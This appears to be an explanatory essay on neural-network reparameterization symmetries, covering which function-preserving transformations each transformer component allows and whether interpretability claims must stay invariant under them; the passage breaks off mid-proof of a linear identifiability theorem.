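# Must interpretability claims be invariant under reparameterization of a network?

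## How one network can be written in many ways

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Interpretability researchers study those numbers, and the intermediate values the network computes with them, to explain why it produces the outputs it does. But quite different sets of internal numbers can compute exactly the same function. If a researcher finds that a certain internal value is large, or that two internal vectors are at right angles, there is often a second network with identical behaviour where that isn't true. It is then unclear whether the finding is a fact about the network or about one way of writing it down.

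### Weights, activations and layers

The input to a network is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. A layer turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit in the layer, or neuron, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (its bias), and then usually applies a simple fixed function to the total. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and their activations are called hidden activations.

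Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. A layer's weights can be collected in a matrix with one row for each neuron, and its activations in a vector h with d entries, where d is the number of neurons in the layer. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) defines a network's function as the composition of its layers' functions, in which the first layer acts on the input, the second acts on the result, and so on. This function maps each possible input to an output but does not specify the hidden activations in between.

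### The smallest example

Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output, with no biases and no ReLU. The hidden neuron multiplies the input by a weight b, so its activation is h = b·x. The output multiplies that activation by a weight a, so the network computes f(x) = a·b·x.

With (a, b) = (1, 1), an input of x = 3 gives a hidden activation of 3 and an output of 3. With (a, b) = (10, 0.1), the same input gives a hidden activation of 0.3 and the same output. The two settings agree on every input because a·b = 1 in both, so no one can tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone, even though their hidden activations differ by a factor of ten.

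Replacing b with g·b and a with a/g leaves the product unchanged for any nonzero number g. The step from the first setting to the second uses g = 0.1. Most changes to the weights do alter the function. For example, setting them to (2, 1) doubles every output.

### The general linear rule

With more than one hidden neuron, an invertible matrix D plays the role of g. Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden vector h by a matrix W. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) states the rule for replacing h with Dh and W with W·D⁻¹, where D⁻¹ is the inverse of D. The next layer then computes W·D⁻¹·D·h, which equals W·h, as before. If h is a matrix U times the input, replacing U with D·U produces the new hidden vector. Any bias in that first layer must also be multiplied by D.

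A case with two hidden neurons is small enough to check by hand. Let D have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so D⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and let the input be x = (1, 2).

| | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix | U, rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) | D·U, rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) |
| Hidden vector | h = (5, 2) | Dh = (7, 2) |
| Second matrix | W, rows (2, 3) and (1, 4) | W·D⁻¹, rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) |
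| Output | (16, 13) | (16, 13) |

Cain tried the same thing on a small trained network that classifies images of handwritten digits. He inserted a matrix D just before the final classifier and put its inverse into the classifier's weights. The network made the same prediction on every test image before and after the change, and its output scores differed by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error.

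Inserting D as an extra step is easier than absorbing it into the existing weights. The first matrix can absorb D in the linear example, but it usually cannot when ReLU or a similar function comes between that matrix and h. The range of permissible D then shrinks by an amount that depends on the architecture.

### Reparameterizations, groups and orbits

A reparameterization changes a network's weights, and with them its hidden activations, without changing its input-output function. The change from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is an example. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, adds the useful condition that one must be able to state the rule without knowing the weights, so that it would work before, during or after training. "Multiply b by g and divide a by g" meets this condition.

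The symmetry group is the set of all reparameterizations that a given architecture allows at a given place in the network. For the one-neuron network, it consists of all rescalings by a nonzero g. Van Nierop explains why these sets are groups in the mathematical sense. Making two function-preserving changes in succession also preserves the function, as does making no change. Every change in the set can also be undone. For example, rescaling by 10 undoes rescaling by 0.1.

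Two groups come up constantly. GL(d), the general linear group, contains all invertible linear maps of d-dimensional space, including the matrix D in the table. A matrix that sets one coordinate to zero is not in GL(d), because the original value can't be recovered. O(d), the orthogonal group, contains the maps in GL(d) that preserve lengths and angles. These are the rotations and reflections, such as a quarter-turn of the plane. GL(1) contains all nonzero numbers, while O(1) contains only 1 and −1. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are therefore related by O(1), but (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are related only by GL(1).

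The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that reparameterizations can reach from it. For (1, 1), that is the curve of all pairs whose product is 1. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), an online research notebook, describes the weights in statistical terms as only partially identified. Even complete knowledge of the inputs and outputs would narrow them down only to a set of equivalent settings.

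In the one-neuron network, an orbit contains every weight setting that computes the same function as long as a·b is not zero, since two pairs with the same nonzero product are always related by some g. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a similar result for the last layer of a network. If two networks give identical output scores on all inputs, and their final hidden vectors have the same dimension d, then exactly one invertible matrix relates those hidden vectors. The proof requires the hidden vectors and the final matrices to use all d dimensions.

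Without such a condition, two settings can compute the same function even though no g connects them. For example, (0, 1) and (1, 0) both compute the function that is zero everywhere, but the hidden neuron copies the input in the first and always outputs zero in the second. ReLU networks have less trivial cases. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys results on these "hidden symmetries", which are function-preserving changes that the standard rescalings and reorderings of neurons do not account for.

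A gauge is one choice among equivalent descriptions of the same thing. Writing the one-neuron network with b = 1 is one gauge, and writing it with b = 0.1 is another. The word comes from physics, where its use is somewhat narrower. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, reserve "gauge freedom" for the leeway that certain field quantities have beyond the choice of coordinates and units. Cain and van Nierop both apply "gauge" to networks in the broader sense.

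### What changes and what stays

A quantity is invariant if it has the same value for every member of an orbit, as the product a·b does. It is covariant if it changes by a known rule under reparameterization. Villar and colleagues warn that physicists sometimes say "invariant" when "covariant" would be more precise.

The coordinates of a hidden vector are covariant. In the table they go from (5, 2) to (7, 2), and anyone who knows D can work out the new pair from the old. The rows of W are also covariant, but they transform by the inverse of D, so the row (2, 3) becomes (2, 1). Some quantities are neither invariant nor covariant. For example, the largest coordinate of h is 5 for both (5, 2) and (5, 4), but D turns these vectors into (7, 2) and (9, 4), whose largest coordinates are 7 and 9. The new largest coordinate therefore can't be worked out from the old one and D alone.

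The rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output, is invariant under all of GL(d). Any output W·v of the old matrix is also an output of the new one, which produces it from Dv, and the same holds in reverse. The two matrices therefore have the same set of outputs, and therefore the same rank. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank one because the second row is twice the first. Multiplying it by D⁻¹ gives rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The second row is still twice the first, so the rank is still one.

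A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches space along its principal directions. They give finer information about the matrix, but they change under more reparameterizations. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) relies on the fact that transformations in O(d) preserve the singular values of a table of activations. Transformations in GL(d) can change singular values. For example, the one-by-one matrix b has the singular value 1 in one version of the smallest network and 0.1 in the other.

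Like singular values, dot products can change under D but not under a quarter-turn. The vectors u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) have a dot product of 0, so they are at a right angle. D sends them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a dot product of 1 and an angle of 45 degrees. A quarter-turn sends them to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), whose dot product is still 0. In general, the new dot product is uᵀ·(DᵀD)·v, where the raised T turns a matrix's rows into columns. This equals the old dot product for every u and v only if DᵀD is the identity, the matrix that changes nothing, and O(d) is defined as the set of matrices that meet this condition.

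The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule that defines the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Others have the form uᵀ·G·v, where G is a symmetric matrix for which every nonzero vector has a positive length. If G is DᵀD, here the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), the original u and v have an inner product of 1. Cain points out that taking ordinary dot products after the change is equivalent to using this inner product before it.

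All of this concerns two vectors of the same type, such as two activations. The product of a row of W and an activation stays the same for every D in GL(d), because the change in the row cancels the change in the activation. For example, the row (2, 3) and the activation (5, 2) give 16, and so do their rewritten forms (2, 1) and (7, 2).

### Four claims and two positions

Interpretability researchers say many kinds of things about the insides of networks, and four sample claims cover a good part of the range.

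In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that they believe responds to dogs' heads in any pose. Their evidence is synthetic images built to excite the unit and the photographs that excite it most. A claim such as "this neuron detects dogs" is about a single coordinate of h. In the table above, the first coordinate of the rewritten vector is the sum of the two original ones.

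A researcher who says that two concepts are orthogonal has assigned a vector to each concept and is claiming that the two vectors are at a right angle, which presupposes an inner product.

Whether an activation is large depends on the scale. For the same input, the smallest network had a hidden activation of 3 in one version and 0.3 in the other.

The claim "this direction carries refusal" is about chat models, which decline some requests. Olah and colleagues use "direction" for a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, and hold that features correspond to directions. The claim can mean that adding a certain vector to the activations makes the model refuse, or that a certain linear function of the activations predicts whether it will refuse. Reparameterization multiplies the added vector by D, as it does h, but multiplies the linear function's coefficients by D⁻¹, as it does the rows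 of W.

A purist holds that a claim about a network's internals is meaningful only if it stays true under every reparameterization the architecture allows. On this view, anything that such a reparameterization changes is only a feature of how the network is described.

A pragmatist holds that architecture and training single out a natural description of a network, and that measurements made in that description are informative even if some reparameterization would change them.

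Some published positions do not fall entirely on one side. Karasan requires a statistic to be invariant under reparameterization when researchers interpret it as a property of the input-output function, which leaves room for non-invariant statistics with a more modest interpretation. Cain would accept either invariant quantities or measurements in coordinates the researcher has explicitly chosen.

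## Which reparameterizations each part of a transformer allows

Purists and pragmatists disagree about what reparameterizations mean for interpretability, but both need to know which ones a network allows. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the allowed reparameterizations differ from one part of the network to the next.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of d numbers for each one in a table called the embedding. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately. Every layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. After the last layer, the stream is normalized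 once more, and a matrix called the unembedding turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The reading point is the place in the network where a researcher reads an activation. A map D belongs to the symmetry group at that point if, for any values of the weights, the weights before the point can apply D and the weights after it can undo D.

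### Feed-forward units

A plain feed-forward layer computes W₂·ReLU(W₁·x), where x is the normalized residual stream vector. Replacing W₁ with DW₁, for any matrix D, changes the pre-activations from z = W₁·x to Dz. Because ReLU is applied before W₂, adjusting W₂ can undo this change only if some fixed matrix D′ satisfies ReLU(Dz) = D′·ReLU(z) for every z.

Reordering the units meets this condition because ReLU acts on every unit in the same way. Multiplying a unit's total by a positive number c also meets it, since ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z). Multiplying by a negative number does not, because totals of 3 and 5 would both become negative, ReLU would set both to 0, and W₂ would receive the same value from that unit in either case.

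Mixing two units fails as well. The totals (3, −1) and (3, −2) both give the activations (3, 0). If D replaced the first total with the sum of the two, ReLU would give 2 in one case and 1 in the other, and no fixed matrix can produce both numbers from (3, 0). Similar examples rule out every D that mixes totals. The group for ReLU units therefore consists of reorderings (permutations) combined with positive rescalings.

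Zhao and colleagues list sign flips as a symmetry for tanh, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, has neither this property nor ReLU's rescaling property exactly, so it allows only reordering. Reorderings also meet van Nierop's conditions, so his conclusion that the nonlinearity leaves only the identity map here is too strict. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) includes reorderings in its symmetry group and mentions the ReLU rescalings as a symmetry outside it.

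Rotations of the hidden units are not allowed reparameterizations, even though W₂ can undo any rotation. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which rotates activations to store them with fewer bits, points out that the weights cannot fully absorb such a rotation. The network has to apply it as an extra step between ReLU and W₂, which changes the architecture.

Many recent models use gated units. Each unit computes two weighted sums of x, applies a smooth function such as SiLU to the first (the gate), and multiplies the result by the second (the linear branch). Because the linear branch has no nonlinearity, a reparameterization can multiply it by any nonzero number and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same number. Suppose the gate gives 0.5 after SiLU, the linear branch gives 4 and the outgoing weight is 3, so the unit contributes 0.5·4·3 = 6. Multiplying the linear branch by −2 changes the activation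 from 2 to −4, and dividing the outgoing weight by −2 changes it to −1.5, so the contribution is still 6. Both the sign and the size of a gated unit's activation are therefore arbitrary. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) presents a training method built around symmetries of this kind, including the rescaling of ReLU and gated units.

### Queries and keys

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head multiplies x by the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to get a query q, a key k and a value v, each with d_head entries. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by the matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream.

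Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. Multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the transposed inverse of M changes each query q to Mq and each key k to (M⁻¹)ᵀk, but the score stays the same because qᵀ·Mᵀ·(M⁻¹)ᵀ·k = qᵀk. For example, if M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), its transposed inverse has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The query (2, 1) and the key (1, 3) have a score of 5. They become (3, 1) and (1, 2), whose score is also 5.

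The reparameterizations allowed for the queries and keys of one head form the group GL(d_head), which contains every invertible d_head × d_head matrix M. The product W_Qᵀ·W_K is the same for every M, so *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) treats it as the head's standard description.

A change to a head's query coordinates needs a matching change to its key coordinates, and neither change can mix coordinates between heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) examines a layer with two heads of width four. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder its eight coordinates, 39,168 mix coordinates between heads, and these are not symmetries in general because each head applies its own softmax. In a numerical check on random weights, exchanging one coordinate between the heads changed the attention output, and so did reordering the query coordinates without reordering the keys.

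Most current language models use rotary position encoding, which makes this group smaller. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes qᵀ·T(s)·k, where T(s) is the combined rotation for two tokens s positions apart. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) attributes the loss of symmetry to T(s), which sits between W_Q and W_K and keeps the two changes from cancelling. The paper also shows that older sinusoidal encodings leave the original symmetry intact, because the model adds them to the token vectors before it computes queries and keys, so no matrix comes between W_Q and W_K.

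*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) derives which reparameterizations remain. At distance s = 0 the rotation does nothing, so the keys must still change by the transposed inverse of M. To keep the scores the same at every other distance, M must also commute with every T(s), meaning that applying the two in either order gives the same result.

Doubling the first coordinate of a pair fails this test. Doubling and then making a quarter-turn takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), but the opposite order takes it to (0, 1). A map that moves content between pairs also fails, because the pairs turn at different speeds. Each pair therefore allows only a rotation combined with a uniform stretch, and the query must shrink by the same factor that the key grows. This leaves each head with d_head free numbers instead of d_head², or 128 instead of 16,384 for a head of width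 128.

*GaugeQuant* describes a still smaller group because it considers only rotations, which leaves one angle for each pair. The method aims to flatten extreme activations and does not use this freedom because it is too limited for that purpose.

### Values and outputs

The values pass through a weighted sum and then W_O. Both steps are linear, so W_V can absorb any invertible matrix M if W_O absorbs its inverse. The group is again GL(d_head), and M can differ from the matrix chosen for the queries. Rotary encoding doesn't restrict M because it isn't applied to the values.

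Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. Those heads must therefore share one M, as *GaugeQuant* notes for rotations. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 sets of values has 8 free choices of M instead of 32. The query heads in a group must also share one key map.

Biases also allow some shifts. Adding a fixed vector t to every value adds t to the weighted sum, since the attention weights sum to one, and the output layer's bias can cancel this by subtracting W_O·t. Adding t to every key adds qᵀt to all the scores for a given query, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Rotary encoding does not allow this key shift, because the added number would vary with the distance between the tokens.

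The order of the heads is also arbitrary, since the layer adds up their outputs. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* combines these symmetries into a single group for standard attention, made up of two general linear groups for each head and the permutations of whole heads.

### The residual stream under RMSNorm

Each layer adds its output to the vector already in the stream. If D multiplies one layer's output, it must therefore also multiply the embedding and every other layer's output, or the sum will not be D times the original. Van Nierop shows this by giving each weight matrix its own arbitrary transformation and working out which ones have to coincide. The connections that carry the old vector forward unchanged require a single transformation for the entire stack, whereas each head keeps its own.

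Van Nierop adds that the coordinates could change freely from layer to layer in a modified transformer with an extra matrix in each of these connections. An ordinary transformer has the identity matrix there, so he calls it partly gauge-fixed, meaning that its design already fixes some of the arbitrary choices.

The layers read the stream through a normalization. Without it, they could undo any D in GL(d). RMSNorm, the usual normalization in recent language models, divides h by its root mean square, √(m + ε), where m is the average of the squared coordinates and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain.

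Without its gains, RMSNorm maps Rh to R times its output for h for any rotation or reflection R, because R preserves the length of h and therefore m. The next matrix can absorb the inverse of R, so the group contains every member of O(d).

Root-mean-square normalization does not allow uneven stretching. Doubling the first coordinate turns (3, 4) into (6, 4) and raises the root mean square from about 3.54 to 5.10, but it does not change (0, 4) or its root mean square. The second coordinate of the normalized vector therefore falls by about 31 percent for (3, 4) and stays the same for (0, 4), and no fixed matrix can correct both. In general, D must multiply the length of every vector by the same factor, so it must be an orthogonal matrix times a single number c.

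That number gives one more symmetry, which is only approximate. Multiply the embedding, and everything the layers write, by a positive c. The stream becomes c·h, and RMSNorm without its gains returns

c·h / √(c²·m + ε) = h / √(m + ε/c²).

The factor c cancels except that it changes the effective size of ε, so the rescaling preserves the function less closely when the stream vectors are short. If m is 1 and ε is 0.00001, multiplying the stream by 10 changes the normalized vector by about five parts in a million. If m is 0.0001, which is possible early in a network, the same change makes the normalized vector about 5 percent longer.

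### What the gains change

Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of gains and n the normalized vector before the gains apply. A layer that reads the stream with a matrix W computes W·Γ·n. We can absorb the gains into W by setting every gain to 1 and replacing W with W·Γ, which gives the same result. W·Γ can then absorb the inverse of any rotation. Karasan uses this step to justify O(d) for RMSNorm models.

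Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, keeps the gains where they are and requires the vector to change by the same R before and after they are applied. The new gains Γ′ must then satisfy Γ′·R = R·Γ. For a single entry of R, this means γ′ᵢ·Rᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ·γⱼ, so wherever Rᵢⱼ is not zero, the new gain i must equal the old gain j. If the old gains all differ, each row of R can have only one nonzero entry, and since R preserves lengths, that entry is 1 or −1. R must therefore be a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and flips the signs of some of them.

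If the gains are 1 and 2, for example, a quarter-turn swaps the coordinates and flips one sign, so the gains become 2 and 1. A 45-degree turn would require replacing the gains with a matrix with rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). This matrix mixes the coordinates, which gains cannot do because they scale each coordinate separately.

Coordinates with equal gains could still mix, but only if their gains are equal at every normalization along the stream. Sweeney checked five public models and found up to 345 coordinates with tied gains in a single layer, but no pair that was tied throughout a model. He also applied random signed permutations to Llama, Qwen and other RMSNorm models, and no output score changed by more than about 0.00013.

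A model with separate gains still allows all of O(d), not only the smaller group in this result. One can absorb the gains, set them to 1 and rotate the stream. The resulting weights are still a setting of the same architecture, and they lie in the orbit of the original ones. Sweeney separates his theorem from the question of which transformations preserve the input-output function. His smaller group suits someone who wants to carry a list of coordinates, such as the ten most active ones, from one copy of a model to another. A purist has to use O(d), whether or not the stored model has separate gains.

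The gains also allow rescaling just after the normalization. Shirodkar notes that one can multiply a gain by a positive number and divide the matching column of the next matrix by the same number. The scale of each coordinate in the vector after the gains is therefore arbitrary, although the stream does not change.

### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average of h's coordinates from each coordinate. The average measures how far h extends along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), so the subtraction removes that component. The rest of LayerNorm resembles RMSNorm. Rotating or reflecting h before the subtraction gives the same result as doing so afterward only if the rotation or reflection maps the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. Otherwise, the subtraction removes a different component in each case. This is why Karasan restricts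 the group to members of O(d) that fix the all-ones vector, and why van Nierop describes it as the rotations of a space with one dimension fewer.

Independent sign flips break the rule. Subtracting the average, 2, from the vector (3, 1) gives (1, −1). If the second sign is flipped first, the vector is (3, −1), and subtracting its average, 1, gives (2, −2). The rule requires (1, 1), which is the first result with its second sign flipped. With the gains in place, Sweeney finds that only permutations and one overall sign flip remain allowed. When he applied independent sign flips to GPT-2, an output score changed by as much as 105.8.

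LayerNorm allows one kind of reparameterization that RMSNorm does not. If everything that reads the stream does so through LayerNorm, the stream's component along the all-ones vector has no effect on the output. The weights that write to the stream can therefore add any multiple of that vector, including one that depends linearly on h. Such changes are not in O(d), and they alter angles between raw stream vectors, so a LayerNorm stream has the same geometry in every description only after subtracting each vector's mean.

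### How many directions are redundant

Van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions in the continuous part of his group for GPT-2, about 1.3 percent of the parameters. Of these, 1,179,648 come from the attention heads. There are 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head is 64 wide and has two general linear groups. The other 293,761 are rotations of the residual stream that fix the all-ones vector, which are allowed once the network's gains have been absorbed. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* finds over 1.1 million for a model of similar size, counting the attention symmetries but not rotations of the stream.

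For the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, van Nierop gives 201 million dimensions. His formula assumes a full general linear group at the queries and keys, which LLaMA's rotary encoding does not allow. With 80 layers of 64 heads, each 128 wide, this makes his figure about 83 million too high.

### The final hidden vector

The unembedding multiplies the final hidden vector z to produce the scores. Whether z is defined only up to an invertible linear map, as is often said, depends on which models one considers.

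The first class to consider contains every model that applies an unembedding W to a final vector z of d numbers, however it computes z from the text. For any invertible d × d matrix A, a model that computes Az and uses W·A⁻¹ is also in the class and gives the same scores, though it may need a quite different network to compute Az. The group of these matrices, GL(d), is therefore a symmetry of the class. Lee and Kondor's theorem about final hidden vectors concerns this kind of setting.

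In a fixed transformer, z has to come out of the final normalization. With RMSNorm, and ignoring ε, the vector n always has length √d and so lies on a sphere. The gains stretch that sphere along the coordinate axes, so z = Γ·n lies on an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. A permissible map A has to turn this ellipsoid into another that new gains Γ′ could have produced. Then Γ′⁻¹·A·Γ takes the sphere to itself and must be some R in O(d), which gives

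A = Γ′·R·Γ⁻¹.

Together, R and Γ′ have d(d+1)/2 free parameters, compared with d² for GL(d). When d is 768, that is 295,296 instead of 589,824. R must also be the rotation applied to the whole residual stream, and after a final LayerNorm it must preserve the all-ones direction.

This excludes the matrix D from the earlier examples, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the gains are both 1, z lies on a circle, and D turns the circle into a tilted ellipse. Gains can stretch the circle only along the axes, so no parameter setting of this architecture produces Dz. Cain could use an arbitrary matrix before the final classifier of his digit network because he inserted it as an extra step.

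Some models tie their embeddings, so the embedding and the unembedding share one table of token vectors. Rotating the stream turns each token vector e into R·e in the embedding, while undoing A in the unembedding turns it into Γ′⁻¹·R·Γ·e. Tying requires these two results to agree for every token, so if the token vectors span the whole space, Γ′·R = R·Γ. Sweeney obtained the same equation by leaving the gains in place, but here the architecture imposes it at the final normalization. If the final gains all differ, only signed permutations of the stream are allowed. If they are all equal, every R in O(d) is allowed. The common rescaling by c is also allowed, because dividing the final gains by c keeps the scores the same.

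Softmax allows one more change to the weights that does not affect z. Adding the same vector u to every row of an untied unembedding shifts every score by uᵀz and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This counts as a reparameterization only if the network's output is defined as the probabilities rather than the scores.

### The groups by reading point

| Reading point | Architecture | Maps of the activation that preserve the function |
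|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings |
| | GELU | Permutations |
| | Gated with SiLU | Permutations and nonzero rescalings, including sign flips |
| Queries and keys of a head | No rotary encoding | GL(d_head), with the transposed inverse on the keys |
| | Rotary encoding | A rotation and a uniform stretch within each pair of coordinates |
| Values of a head | With or without rotary encoding | GL(d_head), shared by query heads that share values |
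| Residual stream | RMSNorm, gains absorbed | O(d), and nearly a common rescaling |
| | RMSNorm, gains left in place | Signed permutations, and nearly a common rescaling |
| | LayerNorm, gains absorbed | Members of O(d) that keep the all-ones direction, and nearly a common rescaling; the component along that direction is free |
| | LayerNorm, gains left in place | Permutations and one overall sign, and nearly a common rescaling; the all-ones component is free |
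| Final hidden vector | Any model with an unembedding | GL(d) |
| | After RMSNorm, untied | Γ′·R·Γ⁻¹ with R in O(d) |
| | After RMSNorm, tied, final gains all different | Signed permutations, and nearly a common rescaling |

Published descriptions of a transformer's symmetry group differ partly because they cover different parts of the network. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026), for instance, allows only permutations of the residual stream but any invertible linear map inside the heads. A reparameterization that changes activations at one point in the network may also leave them unchanged at another. Yao and colleagues observe that the query-key maps don't affect the residual stream, so they give no reason to doubt angles measured there. Rotating the stream leaves the queries, keys, values and feed-forward activations unchanged.

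The objection that any invertible matrix could be inserted is therefore often too strong. It is correct for the values of an attention head, but not for ReLU units, which no reparameterization in the table can mix with one another, or for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where every exact reparameterization preserves right angles. A researcher can still require a result to hold under all of GL(d), perhaps to compare models with different architectures, but the fact that some reparameterizations preserve the function does not by itself justify that requirement.

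## Three meanings of "the same model"

Whether a claim should stay true when someone rewrites a model depends on when two versions count as the same model. One standard is that they compute the same function. A stricter standard is that they also lie in the same orbit, meaning that a reparameterization can turn one into the other. The strictest is that their weights are identical.

The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the one-neuron network lie in the same orbit but have different weights. Two models can also compute the same function without lying in the same orbit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give two small ReLU networks as an example:

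f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks differ only in whether they subtract 1 after the inner ReLU or before it. If x₁ is at least 1, the order makes no difference. If x₁ is less than 1, the outer ReLU never receives a positive number, so both networks output zero. But for the input (0.5, 0), the first hidden layer's activations are (0.5, 0) in f and (0, 0) in g. ReLU units allow only reordering and positive rescaling, which can't turn (0.5, 0) into (0, 0).

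Moving the 1 turns f into g, but it does not meet van Nierop's condition for a reparameterization, because moving a bias to an earlier layer would change the function that most networks compute.

### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues studied attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output, relative to a baseline input such as a black image. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs. They argue that attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and that definition doesn't mention hidden units. Training may also reach either of two equivalent weight settings, depending on where it starts, and they think this shouldn't change the attributions.

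Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the function's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It satisfies the axiom because the slopes depend only on the function. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), it attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both f and g.

DeepLift, an earlier method, passes credit backward through the hidden units and gives different answers for the two networks. In f, the total entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but the output rises only from 0 to 1. DeepLift therefore halves the contributions of 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the total and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the contributions stay at 2 and −1.

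The axiom is still in use, for example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states it as a requirement that attributions ignore every aspect of the implementation. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) uses it to criticize a method that detects interactions between input features from a network's first layer, since two networks with the same function can have very different first layers.

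This requirement is reasonable for attributing outputs to inputs, but it can't apply to all of interpretability. Researchers who study mechanisms want to know how a network computes its output, and different algorithms can compute the same function. One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050. The claim "this program keeps a running total" is true of only the first, so the equal-function standard would rule it out, along with every other claim about which algorithm a program uses.

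The same-orbit standard is less restrictive. For example, the claim "some hidden unit is active whenever x₁ is positive" is true of f but false of g. It is still true of every network in f's orbit, because reordering and positive rescaling cannot make an active unit inactive.

### Several explanations of one network

Even identical weights don't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations of how it computed XOR.

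They first looked for circuits, subsets of the neurons and connections that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values matched the neuron's activations. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the activations of those neurons and checked whether the output changed as expected under that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

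When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

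It's not clear how much of this applies to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few chances to fail. They did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each.

Every explanation concerns the same fixed weights, so reparameterization doesn't cause this ambiguity. Reordering the neurons would change their positions in each circuit but leave the count at 85. Requiring claims to be invariant therefore wouldn't determine which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting several explanations, if they are useful for prediction and control, or adopting stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states.

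### When equal outputs determine the hidden vectors

At the last layer, the equal-function and same-orbit standards nearly coincide. Lee and Kondor proved this for models with equal scores. An earlier theorem by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, assumes only equal probabilities.

Let z(x) be a model's final hidden vector for a text x, with d entries, and let w(y) be the unembedding row for a token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(w(y)·z(x)). Let a second model have vectors z′(x) and w′(y), also with d entries. By the theorem, if the two models give the same probabilities for every text and a diversity condition holds, then there is a single invertible matrix A such that z′(x) = A·z(x) for every text.

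The proof is short. Dividing the probability of a token y by that of a fixed token y₀ cancels the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. The logarithm of this ratio is (w(y) − w(y₀))·z(x), and it must be the same number in both models. Repeating this for d different tokens y gives d equations, which we can write together as

L·z(x) = L′·z′(x),

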